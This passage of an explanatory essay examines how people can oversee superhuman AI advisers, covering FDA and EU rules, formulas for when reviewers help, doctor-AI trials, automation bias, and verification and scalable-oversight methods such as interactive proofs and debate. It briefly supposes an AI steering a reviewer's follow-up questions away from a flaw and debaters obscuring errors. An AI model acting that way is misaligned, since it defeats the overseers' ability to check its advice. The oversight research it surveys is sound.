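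In the United States, the important test is whether clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA's current guidance on this test dates from 29 January 2026, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. The January revision made the test easier to pass. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* reports that a summary of the software's general approach is now enough if it lets the clinician understand the basis of the recommendation. The FDA also no longer intends to object when software names a single option, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* gives the example of software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's history.

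Time pressure still counts against an exemption, but the FDA has not said which decisions are "time-critical" (Covington, *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance*, 2026). According to Covington, the FDA's guidance also does not specifically address AI or advice given directly to patients. Software that does not qualify for the exemption can still be sold, but the FDA regulates it as a medical device (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026).

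### Advice that no human can reconstruct

Article 14 does not explicitly require overseers to follow a system's reasoning. On a narrow reading, a hospital could use an AI system that nobody understands, provided the staff knew how accurate it was, which patients the developers had tested it on and how to overrule it. The European Commission acknowledges on its *AI Act* page that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision.

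But the law also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and Sterz and colleagues take this to mean that the oversight must reduce risk by at least some minimum amount. A doctor who may overrule every recommendation but cannot tell which ones are bad does not reduce the risk much. Sterz and colleagues expect the courts to settle what "effective" means.

The US test similarly depends on what "basis" means. If it means the data, clinical studies and general method, developers could summarise it even for a superintelligent system, but they could not if it means the reasons for giving a particular drug to a particular patient. The stricter reading fits the purpose of the test better, because clinicians who cannot reconstruct the advice have little choice but to rely primarily on the software.

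On that reading, a superintelligent adviser would lose the exemption, and the FDA would regulate it as a device. This would be sensible, because the agency could then ask for evidence that patients do better with the system, which trials can provide even if nobody can follow its reasoning. The rules for such devices are still at an early stage. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to evaluate devices based on generative AI before they go on sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to draft guidance over the coming year. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

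### Three levels of oversight

People can oversee an AI adviser by reviewing each recommendation, setting rules and limits for the system, or having an institution decide whether anyone may use it.

| Decision | The single recommendation | The system's rules and limits | The institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | The doctor and patient accept or refuse it. | The hospital decides which patients and drugs the system may advise on. | A regulator licenses the system and can withdraw it. |
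| Pension fund | The trustees approve or reject the trade. | The fund caps its holdings in any one company. | A financial supervisor can restrict the system's use. |
| Theorem | Mathematicians read the formal statement. | They agree on the axioms and the proof assistant. | Journals accept papers and can retract them. |
| Drug candidate | The company decides whether to pay for tests. | The trial plan sets doses and rules for stopping early. | A regulator permits or halts trials and sales. |

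Gaube and colleagues similarly divide oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects one report, a committee restricts the AI system to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends its use for the conditions where it has gone wrong.

The advantage of the higher levels is that they need a different kind of knowledge. A regulator doesn't have to know why the system chose a drug for one patient, only whether patients who followed its advice did better than others. But this evidence takes time to collect, and some patients may suffer harm before anyone changes the limits. The higher levels also depend partly on the people below them. If doctors stop examining individual recommendations critically, the committee and the regulator will hear of fewer strange cases.

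Green proposes institutional oversight instead of relying on individual reviewers. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and provide evidence for any human oversight it proposes. It could adopt the algorithm only after public review and approval. Green designed this process for governments, but a hospital or pension fund could apply the same standard of evidence.

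### Judging the standards instead of each output

Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, argues for moving human review to the level of rules altogether. The argument starts from a simple model of AI agents that make *r* changes a day to a program. Each change relies on *k* facts about the project, and each fact is out of date with probability *s*. The human team can read *c* changes a day, and a reader notices a change that rests on an outdated fact with probability *d*. The number that escape review each day is

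escaping changes = r × [1 − (1 − s)^k] × (1 − ρd)

where ρ is the share of changes the team reads. It equals 1 as long as the team can keep up, and c ÷ r after that. Suppose the team can read 100 changes a day and notices 80 percent of the affected ones it reads, and each change relies on five facts with a 1 percent chance of being outdated.

| Changes per day | Share read | Resting on an outdated fact | Escaping review |
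|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 percent | 5 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 percent | 49 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 1 percent | 490 | 486 |

Not all of these changes will be wrong, since an outdated fact may make no difference, but human reviewers soon catch almost none of them. Gholinejad therefore proposes that people judge the project's decisions and agreed requirements, which are short, stable and far fewer than the changes, while automatic checks compare every change with those decisions and requirements. Gholinejad labels this as opinion and reports no measured effect of the tool built on it.

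The model describes a problem of volume, which might arise in a busy hospital or when there are too many theorems to check. Pension trustees have time to read every proposed trade, but they cannot recognise a bad one, so *d* is close to zero and nearly all bad trades go undetected however much the trustees read. Because the model keeps *d* fixed, it understates the problem of an adviser that is much cleverer than its reviewers. This strengthens the case for judging standards, provided that people can write good ones.

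Good standards would achieve more in some cases than in others. In mathematics they are nearly sufficient, because a proof that uses only permitted steps from accepted axioms is valid. A hospital could use software to block every drug combination its doctors know to be dangerous, but a recommendation that passed this check could still be the worse treatment. A cap on the pension fund's holdings limits how much a bad trade can lose but does not show whether the trade is bad. Automatic checks can also enforce outdated rules, as Gholinejad acknowledges.

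Strict standards also reduce the benefit of a superintelligent adviser. A hospital could require the system to recommend only treatments in current medical guidelines, which doctors understand. That rule would exclude new treatments, such as the imaginary drug that raised the maximum gain from 3.0 to 9.0 in the earlier example. To allow them, the hospital would have to decide which limits it could safely relax. If only the adviser could determine that, the hospital would again be relying on advice it could not judge.

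## Whether a human reviewer improves on the AI's advice

A reviewer who can overrule an AI adviser will correct some of its mistakes, but will also reject some good advice. Whether the review makes decisions better depends on how often each happens. Suppose the adviser is right in a share *a* of cases. The reviewer spoils correct advice at rate *f* (replacing it with something wrong) and repairs wrong advice at rate *r* (replacing it with the right answer). Then

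accuracy with review = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × r

The first term is the correct advice that survives the review, and the second is the wrong advice that the reviewer puts right. The total is higher than *a* only if

r ÷ f > a ÷ (1 − a)

An accurate adviser gives the reviewer many chances to spoil good advice and few to repair bad advice, so the required ratio rises steeply.

| Adviser's accuracy | Ratio of r to f needed to break even | Highest f allowed if the reviewer repairs half of all errors |
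|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 4 to 1 | 12.5 percent |
| 90 percent | 9 to 1 | 5.6 percent |
| 99 percent | 99 to 1 | 0.5 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 999 to 1 | 0.05 percent |

The doctor in the earlier example chooses correctly between two treatments 80 percent of the time. If the doctor always follows their own judgement, *r* is 80 percent and *f* is 20 percent, a ratio of 4 to 1. That is far below the 49 to 1 needed to improve on a system that is right 98 percent of the time. To help, the doctor would have to overrule the system rarely, and mostly when it is wrong.

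### Doctors, AI and both together

Medicine has the best experiments on this question. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their usual reference works, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which doctors had used the AI scored both their reasoning and their diagnoses. The median score was only two points higher for the doctors with GPT-4, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 by itself scored far higher than either group.

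*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a second trial, which the same group ran between November 2023 and April 2024. In it, 92 doctors had to decide how to manage five patients, often with no single right answer. GPT-4 helped more than in the first trial, but the doctors also spent about two extra minutes per case when using it, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

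*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) compares these trials with others, including a 2025 study by McDuff and colleagues. In that study, 20 doctors and a specially trained version of Google's PaLM 2 listed up to ten possible diagnoses for 302 difficult published cases. The score was how often the list included the right diagnosis.

| Task and AI model | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
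|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 (Goh, 2024) | 74 percent | 76 percent | 92 percent |
| Patient management, GPT-4 (Goh, 2025) | 35.7 percent | 43.0 percent | 43.7 percent |
| List of diagnoses, PaLM 2 (McDuff, 2025) | 44.4 percent | 51.7 percent | 59.1 percent |

In each study the AI alone scored highest. In the management trial, doctors who used the AI scored nearly as high as it did, whereas in the first trial they scored barely higher than doctors without it. One possible reason is that the researchers had carefully refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the doctors had to write their own.

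Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this explanation in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), using the cases from the first trial. They instructed GPT-4 to assess each case separately from the doctor, then list where the two agreed and disagreed and criticise both views. The 70 doctors scored 75 percent without AI, and 82 or 85 percent with it, depending on whether the doctor or the AI went first. The AI alone averaged 87 percent, which was not significantly better than the doctors who used it. This way of working together therefore closed most of the gap between the doctors and the AI, but the doctors still did not outperform it.

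The models used in all four studies are now several generations old, and newer systems have widened the lead over unaided doctors. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* cites a 2026 study in which OpenAI's o1 scored 89 percent on patient management and doctors scored 34 percent. The lead was smaller on 76 real emergency cases, where o1's diagnoses were correct or nearly correct 67.1 percent of the time, against 55.3 percent for doctors. The study had no group of doctors using o1, so it can't show whether they would have improved on its answers or made them worse. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed trials that compared doctors alone, AI alone and doctors with AI, and found that doctors with AI did not consistently beat AI alone.

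### Results beyond medicine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of task, measuring differences in standard deviations so that results on different scales could be compared. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

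The average combines two opposite effects. The combination outperformed both the person and the AI by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 where the AI was better. In over 95 percent of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in decision support.

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a study in which an AI system was right 73 percent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. To improve on it in either task, a reviewer had to correct its wrong answers at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they overturned its right ones. People who were right about 55 percent of the hotel reviews by themselves reached 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. For the birds, people were right 81 percent of the time by themselves and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro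 and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers would be least able to improve on the advice of a superintelligent AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because it comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, and the researchers made only small checks of the agents' work. Still, the pattern is the same as in the first review, even though the technology is very different.

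Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians using AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. Fewer than half of the clinician-AI combinations did better than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the studies behind the 2024 result and argues that the result was pessimistic because the experiments were designed with too little attention to human learning. People who find out after each decision whether the AI was right could learn when to overrule it. This might work for a radiologist who soon gets laboratory results that confirm or refute each diagnosis, but a pension trustee may wait years for an unclear answer.

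Longer use could also make reviewers worse, through the "learned carelessness" mentioned earlier. Few experiments can show whether it does. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using a system.

### Distrust, automation bias and time pressure

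Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten sets of data on tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a patch of skin was cancerous or a video was fake. The AI was right in 77 percent of cases. Their figures allow a rough estimate of *f* and *r*:

- In 21 cases out of 100, people's own judgement went against correct advice. They accepted the advice only 34 percent of the time, so they spoiled about 14 correct answers.
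- In another 13 cases, people were right and the AI was wrong. They kept their own answer 80 percent of the time and so repaired about 10 errors.

People were right about 69 percent of the time alone and 73 or 74 percent of the time with the AI's advice. They would have been right 77 percent of the time if they had accepted all of it. They answered wrongly in about 18 percent of the cases where the advice was right (*f*) and correctly in about 45 percent of the cases where it was wrong (*r*). To match the AI's accuracy, they needed *r* to be 3.3 times *f*, but it was about 2.5 times.

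The main reason was distrust. Reluctance to follow a machine's advice, which psychologists call "algorithm aversion", raises *f*. It is strongest among experts, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). In the ten datasets, people rejected correct advice in about 14 of every 100 cases but gave up their own correct answer in fewer than three. They might have been stubborn, since they changed their minds only a little more often when the advice was right (34 percent) than when it was wrong (20 percent).

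Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to accept a machine's output and disregard evidence against it. It lowers *r*. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

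A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training protects doctors from being misled by AI errors. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, which about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, and their first-choice diagnosis was right 76 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent.

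If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, the loss in the affected cases was about twice as large as these averages suggest. The trial shows that trained doctors can miss serious errors. It is a poorer guide to how often they would miss them in practice, because doctors would soon stop trusting an adviser that was wrong half the time but would have more reason to stop checking a very reliable one.

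*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to check. Advice that goes beyond what any doctor knows would be an extreme case.

Berger and colleagues note that time pressure makes deference more likely, especially when people know that the AI is better than they are. If a reviewer has no time and approves everything, *f* and *r* are both zero in the formula, and accuracy stays at *a*. That is higher than the accuracy of a careful reviewer who wrongly overrides too much good advice. A hospital that measured only accuracy might therefore conclude that rushing its doctors had improved their oversight, even though they were no longer checking the advice.

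### Ways to make review work better

A common proposal is to have reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the AI's advice, so that it cannot sway them. Everett and colleagues found that doctors who answered first and then saw the advice scored 82 percent overall, while those who saw the advice first scored 85 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who answered first scored significantly lower, by 8.9 points.

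Part of the reason may be that the doctor's answer influenced the AI. When the doctor went first, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 percent of sampled cases. When the AI went first, this happened in only 3 percent. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion would have to hide the doctor's answer from the AI as well as the AI's answer from the doctor.

Another approach is to warn reviewers about particular recommendations. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Some doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was in general, and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those without the cues. The method depends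 on the other models detecting the errors, and they may detect a mistake that a researcher inserted more easily than one that the best available system made.

There is weaker evidence that explanations from the AI help. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in their first review. In the second, people did better with AI that explained its advice, but this result came from comparing separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

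#### Combining independent judgements

Berger and colleagues propose withholding the AI's advice from people. A person and the AI judge the case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers tested this method by recombining decisions that people had already made. It beat ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points on average, and needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

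The method works mainly by reducing distrust. The second person sided with correct advice 71 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for people who had already formed a different view. By the same rough arithmetic as before, the method is about 77 percent accurate, which is better than people with advice but no better than the AI alone.

The formula predicts how well the method would work with a much more accurate AI. With two possible answers, the method overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it. If each person is right with probability *h* and everyone's errors are independent, then *r* is h² and *f* is (1 − h)². For two doctors who are each right 80 percent of the time, the ratio of *r* to *f* is 16 to 1, so they improve on the AI only if its accuracy is below about 94 percent. They would lower the accuracy of the 98 percent system to 95.4 percent.

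A hospital could instead require several doctors to agree before they overrule the AI. Each additional doctor multiplies the ratio by four, so three doctors would raise accuracy from 98 percent to 98.2 percent, and five could slightly improve on an AI that is right 99.9 percent of the time. But the doctors' errors are probably not independent, since they learned from the same textbooks. In the ten datasets, the cases that misled the AI tended to mislead people too. People were right about 69 percent of the time overall, but the second person rejected wrong advice only 47 percent of the time.

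Combining human and AI judgements works best when the two make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a 2025 study in which groups of several doctors and several AI models gave the most accurate diagnoses because their errors differed. The study covered more than 2,000 written cases and five models, according to UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx*.

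#### Sending only some cases to people

A person who is less accurate than the AI on average may still be more accurate on certain cases. Suppose an AI that is right 98 percent of the time overall is right for 99.5 percent of ordinary patients, but for only 70 percent of the 5 in every 100 who have unusual combinations of illnesses. If a doctor is right for about 80 percent of those unusual patients, letting the doctor decide their cases raises overall accuracy to about 98.5 percent. The doctor also has to study only one case in 20.

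The evidence for dividing tasks between people and AI is encouraging but limited. In their first review, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that gave people and AI separate parts of a task, and the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In their second review, experiments that divided the work had better results, though this does not prove that the division caused them. An insulin-dosing system that the FDA cleared in 2025 uses a similar division. Doctors set its targets and limits, and it can withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help.

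For a doctor's review to improve on the AI's advice, the hospital has to know in advance which cases are unusual, and the doctor has to be better than the AI at those cases. If the AI is superintelligent, the doctor may be better only when they have information it lacks.

### Letting the AI decide alone

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three co-authors argued in an essay in the medical journal JAMA that doctors should not review AI's decisions at all in some areas of medicine. They say that where AI is consistently better than doctors, a human assigned to correct its errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance", as quoted in Medical Economics. They expect AI to be ready to do some medical tasks alone by 2030, but make an exception for radiology, where AI by itself has not reliably beaten doctors.

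The essay relies on Vaccaro and colleagues' first review and on the first trial by Goh and colleagues. The formula supports the essay's logic, since few reviewers could reach a ratio of 99 to 1. But the trial by Everett and colleagues suggests that human involvement need not make results worse, because doctors who worked with a better-designed system did about as well as the AI alone. Nearly all of the evidence comes from written or simulated cases, in which someone has already collected and organised the relevant facts. Epocrates points out that two of the essay's authors have a financial interest in autonomous care.

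John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that doctors "have to be in the loop", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Many patients may want a doctor, but that does not show that the doctor's involvement improves the treatment. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji urges caution, citing medicine's long experience with trying to improve the quality of care. Better diagnoses do not always lead to better health. In a 2026 trial in Kenya, AI improved diagnoses without significantly reducing treatment failure.

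A more serious objection is that average accuracy counts every error equally. A system that is right 99 percent of the time might still sometimes recommend a fatal dose. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* cites a test of 31 language models on 100 real requests from family doctors to specialists. The models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2 percent of cases, and a model's results on other medical tests only moderately predicted its safety.

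The formula can take severity into account. Review reduces total harm if

r ÷ f > [a ÷ (1 − a)] × (harm from spoiling correct advice ÷ harm from leaving an error in place)

where both harms are averages over the cases in which the reviewer changes the outcome. If the errors that a reviewer catches are 20 times as harmful as those the reviewer introduces, the ratio needed at 99 percent accuracy falls from 99 to 1 to about 5 to 1. A pharmacist who overrules the system only when a dose looks dangerous could easily achieve this, even if they knew much less than the system about which drug was best.

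The objection therefore justifies keeping a reviewer who can recognise the worst errors, but not having a doctor reconsider every recommendation. Some severe errors are easy to recognise, such as recommending a drug the patient is allergic to, but a better adviser would probably make fewer of these. A plausible but mistaken diagnosis of a rare disease is harder to recognise.

Doctors make severe errors too. Everett and colleagues found that AI reduced the number of very low-scoring cases, although in 8 percent of cases, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell after doctors consulted it. Before letting an AI system decide alone, a hospital would need to compare how often the system and the doctors are right and how often they cause serious harm. This comparison requires many patients because the most harmful errors are rare.

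Estimating *f* and *r* would be harder still for the pension fund, because its results depend so much on chance that the trustees may never find out which of their vetoes were mistakes. A mathematician with a proof assistant hardly needs to estimate them. The software almost never rejects a valid formal proof, so *f* is close to zero and the check is worth making however good the adviser is.

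## How to check an answer one could not have produced

A proof assistant can reject a faulty proof without being able to find a sound one. It only has to confirm that each line follows from the ones before it, while the proof's writer had to choose those lines from an enormous number of possibilities. Practical problems can also be easier to check than to solve. A hospital rota that depends on 100 yes-or-no choices has more than a million trillion trillion possible versions, but anyone can check a proposed rota against the rules it has to meet.

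How easy an answer is to check depends on what the adviser claims. The adviser can prove that a rota meeting every rule exists by producing one. It is usually harder to prove as briefly that no such rota exists, or that this one is the best possible. Pension trustees can confirm in minutes that a proposed portfolio keeps every holding below the fund's limit, but not that no other portfolio would serve the members better.

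### A cheap test for a large calculation

A test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 shows how much a reviewer can save. Suppose an AI system claims that C is the product of two matrices (square tables of numbers), A and B. Instead of multiplying them, the reviewer can do the following:

1. Pick a random column *t* of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by *t*, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by *t*.
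4. Reject C if the two results differ.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system's answer, C, has 51 instead of 50. If the reviewer picks the column (1, 1), multiplying it by B and then by A gives (41, 93), while multiplying it by C gives (41, 94), which exposes the error. The column (1, 0) gives (19, 43) both times, because it multiplies the wrong number by zero. Two of the four possible columns of 0s and 1s expose the error.

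The same reasoning works for matrices of any size. If a number in the product is wrong, changing only the random entry that multiplies it always changes the difference between the two results. At most one of that entry's two possible values can therefore make the results match, so a wrong product passes each check with probability at most 1/2. The probability that it passes five independent checks is at most 1/32, and for 20 checks it is less than one in a million.

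Checking saves more arithmetic as the matrices get larger. For matrices with *d* rows and columns, five checks take 15/*d* times as many operations as ordinary multiplication. With 20 rows, that is 11,700 operations instead of 15,600, which is hardly worthwhile. With 1,000 rows, it is about 30 million instead of 2 billion, or 1.5 percent.

Random checks work much less well on a conference schedule that has to meet 1,000 requirements and violates one of them. Checking one requirement at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the violation. To have a 95 percent chance, the organiser would have to check 950 different requirements. A wrong number in a matrix shows up in half of all possible tests, but a clash between two sessions shows up in only one. Random checks are therefore most useful when any error would show up in many of the possible checks.

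### Questioning the adviser

Computer scientists have studied since the 1980s how a weak "verifier" can test the claims of a powerful "prover" it does not trust, by asking questions that a prover with a false claim would probably fail. They call such an exchange an interactive proof. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, adapt the idea to a person who questions a language model and may make mistakes while doing so. Their protocol works as follows:

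1. The reviewer fixes the claim, and any records it refers to, before the conversation starts.
2. The AI system gives its argument.
3. The reviewer chooses something to check, the system supplies the details, and the reviewer carries out the check.
4. If the check fails, the reviewer rejects the claim. If it passes, the reviewer adds to a running measure of evidence.
5. The reviewer accepts once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance, and rejects if the agreed number of rounds runs out first.

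How much evidence a passed check adds depends on two numbers. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and *c* the lowest probability that the reviewer does the check correctly. In the worst case every botched check passes, so

highest chance that a false claim passes = 1 − c × (1 − q)

The evidence for a claim starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by the maximum chance that a false claim would pass that check. A reviewer who will tolerate a 5 percent risk of false acceptance accepts a claim only once the evidence reaches 20, which is 1 ÷ 0.05. If the claim is false, the evidence behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays games that are fair at best, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds whatever the AI system answers, even if it adapts to earlier questions.

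Human error makes each passed check weaker evidence and can also lead a reviewer to reject a correct answer. The table applies the formulas to Freivalds' test, assuming a 5 percent limit on false acceptance and an AI system that always supplies what the reviewer asks for.

| Chance of doing a check correctly | Checks needed | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
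| 100 percent | 5 | 3.1 percent | 100 percent |
| 99 percent | 5 | 3.3 percent | 95 percent |
| 95 percent | 5 | 4.0 percent | 77 percent |
| 90 percent | 6 | 2.8 percent | 53 percent |
| 80 percent | 6 | 4.7 percent | 26 percent |

A careless reviewer can still keep out false claims, but only at the risk of rejecting many true ones. More checks increase that risk because a true claim must pass all of them, and fatigue increases it further. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the reviewer does the first check correctly 98.5 percent of the time and gets slightly less reliable with each further check. The targets are to accept at most 10 percent of false claims and reject at most 20 percent of true ones. A single check doesn't meet the first target, and with more than 11 checks the formulas no longer guarantee the second.

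Splitting a review into small checks can still be better than doing it all at once. In another example, a reviewer who multiplies two 20-row matrices directly is right about 94 percent of the time, so the risk of accepting a wrong product is up to 6 percent. Five Freivalds checks take the same total effort and reduce this risk to about 3 percent. But the reviewer's reliability here is an assumption, and direct multiplication would also meet the targets if it were somewhat less tiring.

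The protocol cannot make up for unreliable checks. If a schedule has 100 requirements and the organiser does nine checks in ten correctly, it takes 332 passed checks to reach the 5 percent limit. With that many checks, the minimum chance of acceptance that the formulas guarantee for a correct schedule is almost zero. The organiser would do better to check each requirement once. Following up suspicious answers is still useful, but the AI system could steer the follow-up questions away from a flaw. The reviewer can count these questions as evidence only by mixing them with random checks at a rate fixed beforehand.

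In the study's simulations, one language model defended an answer and another questioned it, with no human reviewers. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong first answers and 67 percent of its right ones. On 513 harder questions, it accepted 32 percent of the wrong answers and only 25 percent of the right ones, so its approval was no sign that an answer was right. A stronger pair of models did better on the harder questions, with the questioner accepting 37 percent of wrong answers and 73 percent of right ones. The questioning models chose their own challenges and had no evidence threshold, so these results do not test the guarantee. They do suggest that free questioning is a poor substitute for it when the subject is too hard for the questioner.

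The guarantee also requires that the claim be definitely true or false and that the checks have a known chance of exposing an error. A doctor can confirm that a recommended dose matches the patient's weight, but has no set of checks that is sure to catch a worse treatment.

### Debate, critique and decomposition

When reviewers cannot design good checks themselves, another AI system may help. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight, meaning that a weaker judge supervises a stronger system.

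Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the best-known method, debate, in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides who is right. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software:

1. The first system writes a large change to a program.
2. The second claims that one function in it returns a wrong value for a certain input.
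3. The first works through the function on that input and defends the value.
4. The second disputes a single step, which relies on a software library.
5. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company uses a different version.
6. The judge looks up the version.

The judge settles the dispute without reading the program. The method relies on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. It also works only if the argument ends in something the judge can look up. A debate about the pension fund's trade might instead end in a forecast of interest rates, which the trustees are no better able to judge than before the debate.

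In critique, a second model looks for flaws in an answer without having to defend the opposite one, and the judge decides whether each flaw is real. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which such critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Explanations supporting an answer are riskier. Si and colleagues (2024) found that these explanations made fact-checkers faster but also led them to accept wrong answers that sounded convincing.

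Decomposition divides a hard question into easier ones, repeatedly if necessary, and combines the answers, so no reviewer has to understand the whole. But in experiments by Saunders and colleagues in 2020, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument, verdicts on the steps varied widely and the combined result was unreliable. Someone who sees a single step may not notice that a word has changed meaning since the previous step.

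Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, divide the work among specialists who only need to rule answers out. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can say that it is not heart disease. For each multiple-choice question, the method picks one option at random and asks the specialist for that option whether it is correct. When the specialist says no, the researchers record whether the AI system had avoided the option. With *K* options per question,

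estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × share of ruled-out options avoided − (K − 2)

If there are four options and the system avoids the ruled-out one 96 percent of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.96 − 2 = 88 percent. This estimate needs about 3.3 times as many questions as one based on full answers, and it assumes the specialists are right about their own fields. A hospital could use it to predict how often the system will make errors, but not to identify which patients those errors affect.

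### Experiments with human and AI judges

Early results depended on what the judge could see. In 2024 Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge could not read, and found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges to answer questions about it. Judges did better still when the debaters were made more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, included tasks without a hidden text, and on those tasks judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question alone. This second result is more relevant to a superintelligent adviser, whose advantage would lie in reasoning that a reviewer cannot follow even with all the documents.

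Two later experiments with human judges compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, right or wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked 507 people to judge claims about little-known science and technology, and made sure that about half started with a mistaken belief about the topic. The table shows the share of correct judgements before and after the debate or advice.

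| Judges and claims | After a debate | After hearing one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 | 63.2 → 70.1 percent | 61.4 → 60.0 percent |
| People, science and technology | 41.3 → 57.6 percent | 51.3 → 48.8 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science and technology | 85.3 → 79.0 percent | 84.4 → 76.6 percent |

In both experiments, people benefited from seeing a debate but not from hearing a single adviser. This matters for decision support because a doctor or trustee normally hears from one adviser. But the gains were modest. The second experiment offered only two answers, so random guessing would have scored 50 percent, and the judges who saw a debate started with lower accuracy than the others, which left them more to correct. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

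AI judges had mixed results in the same study. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent after reading the debates, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. A hospital could not assume that debates would help a small AI judge as they might help its doctors.

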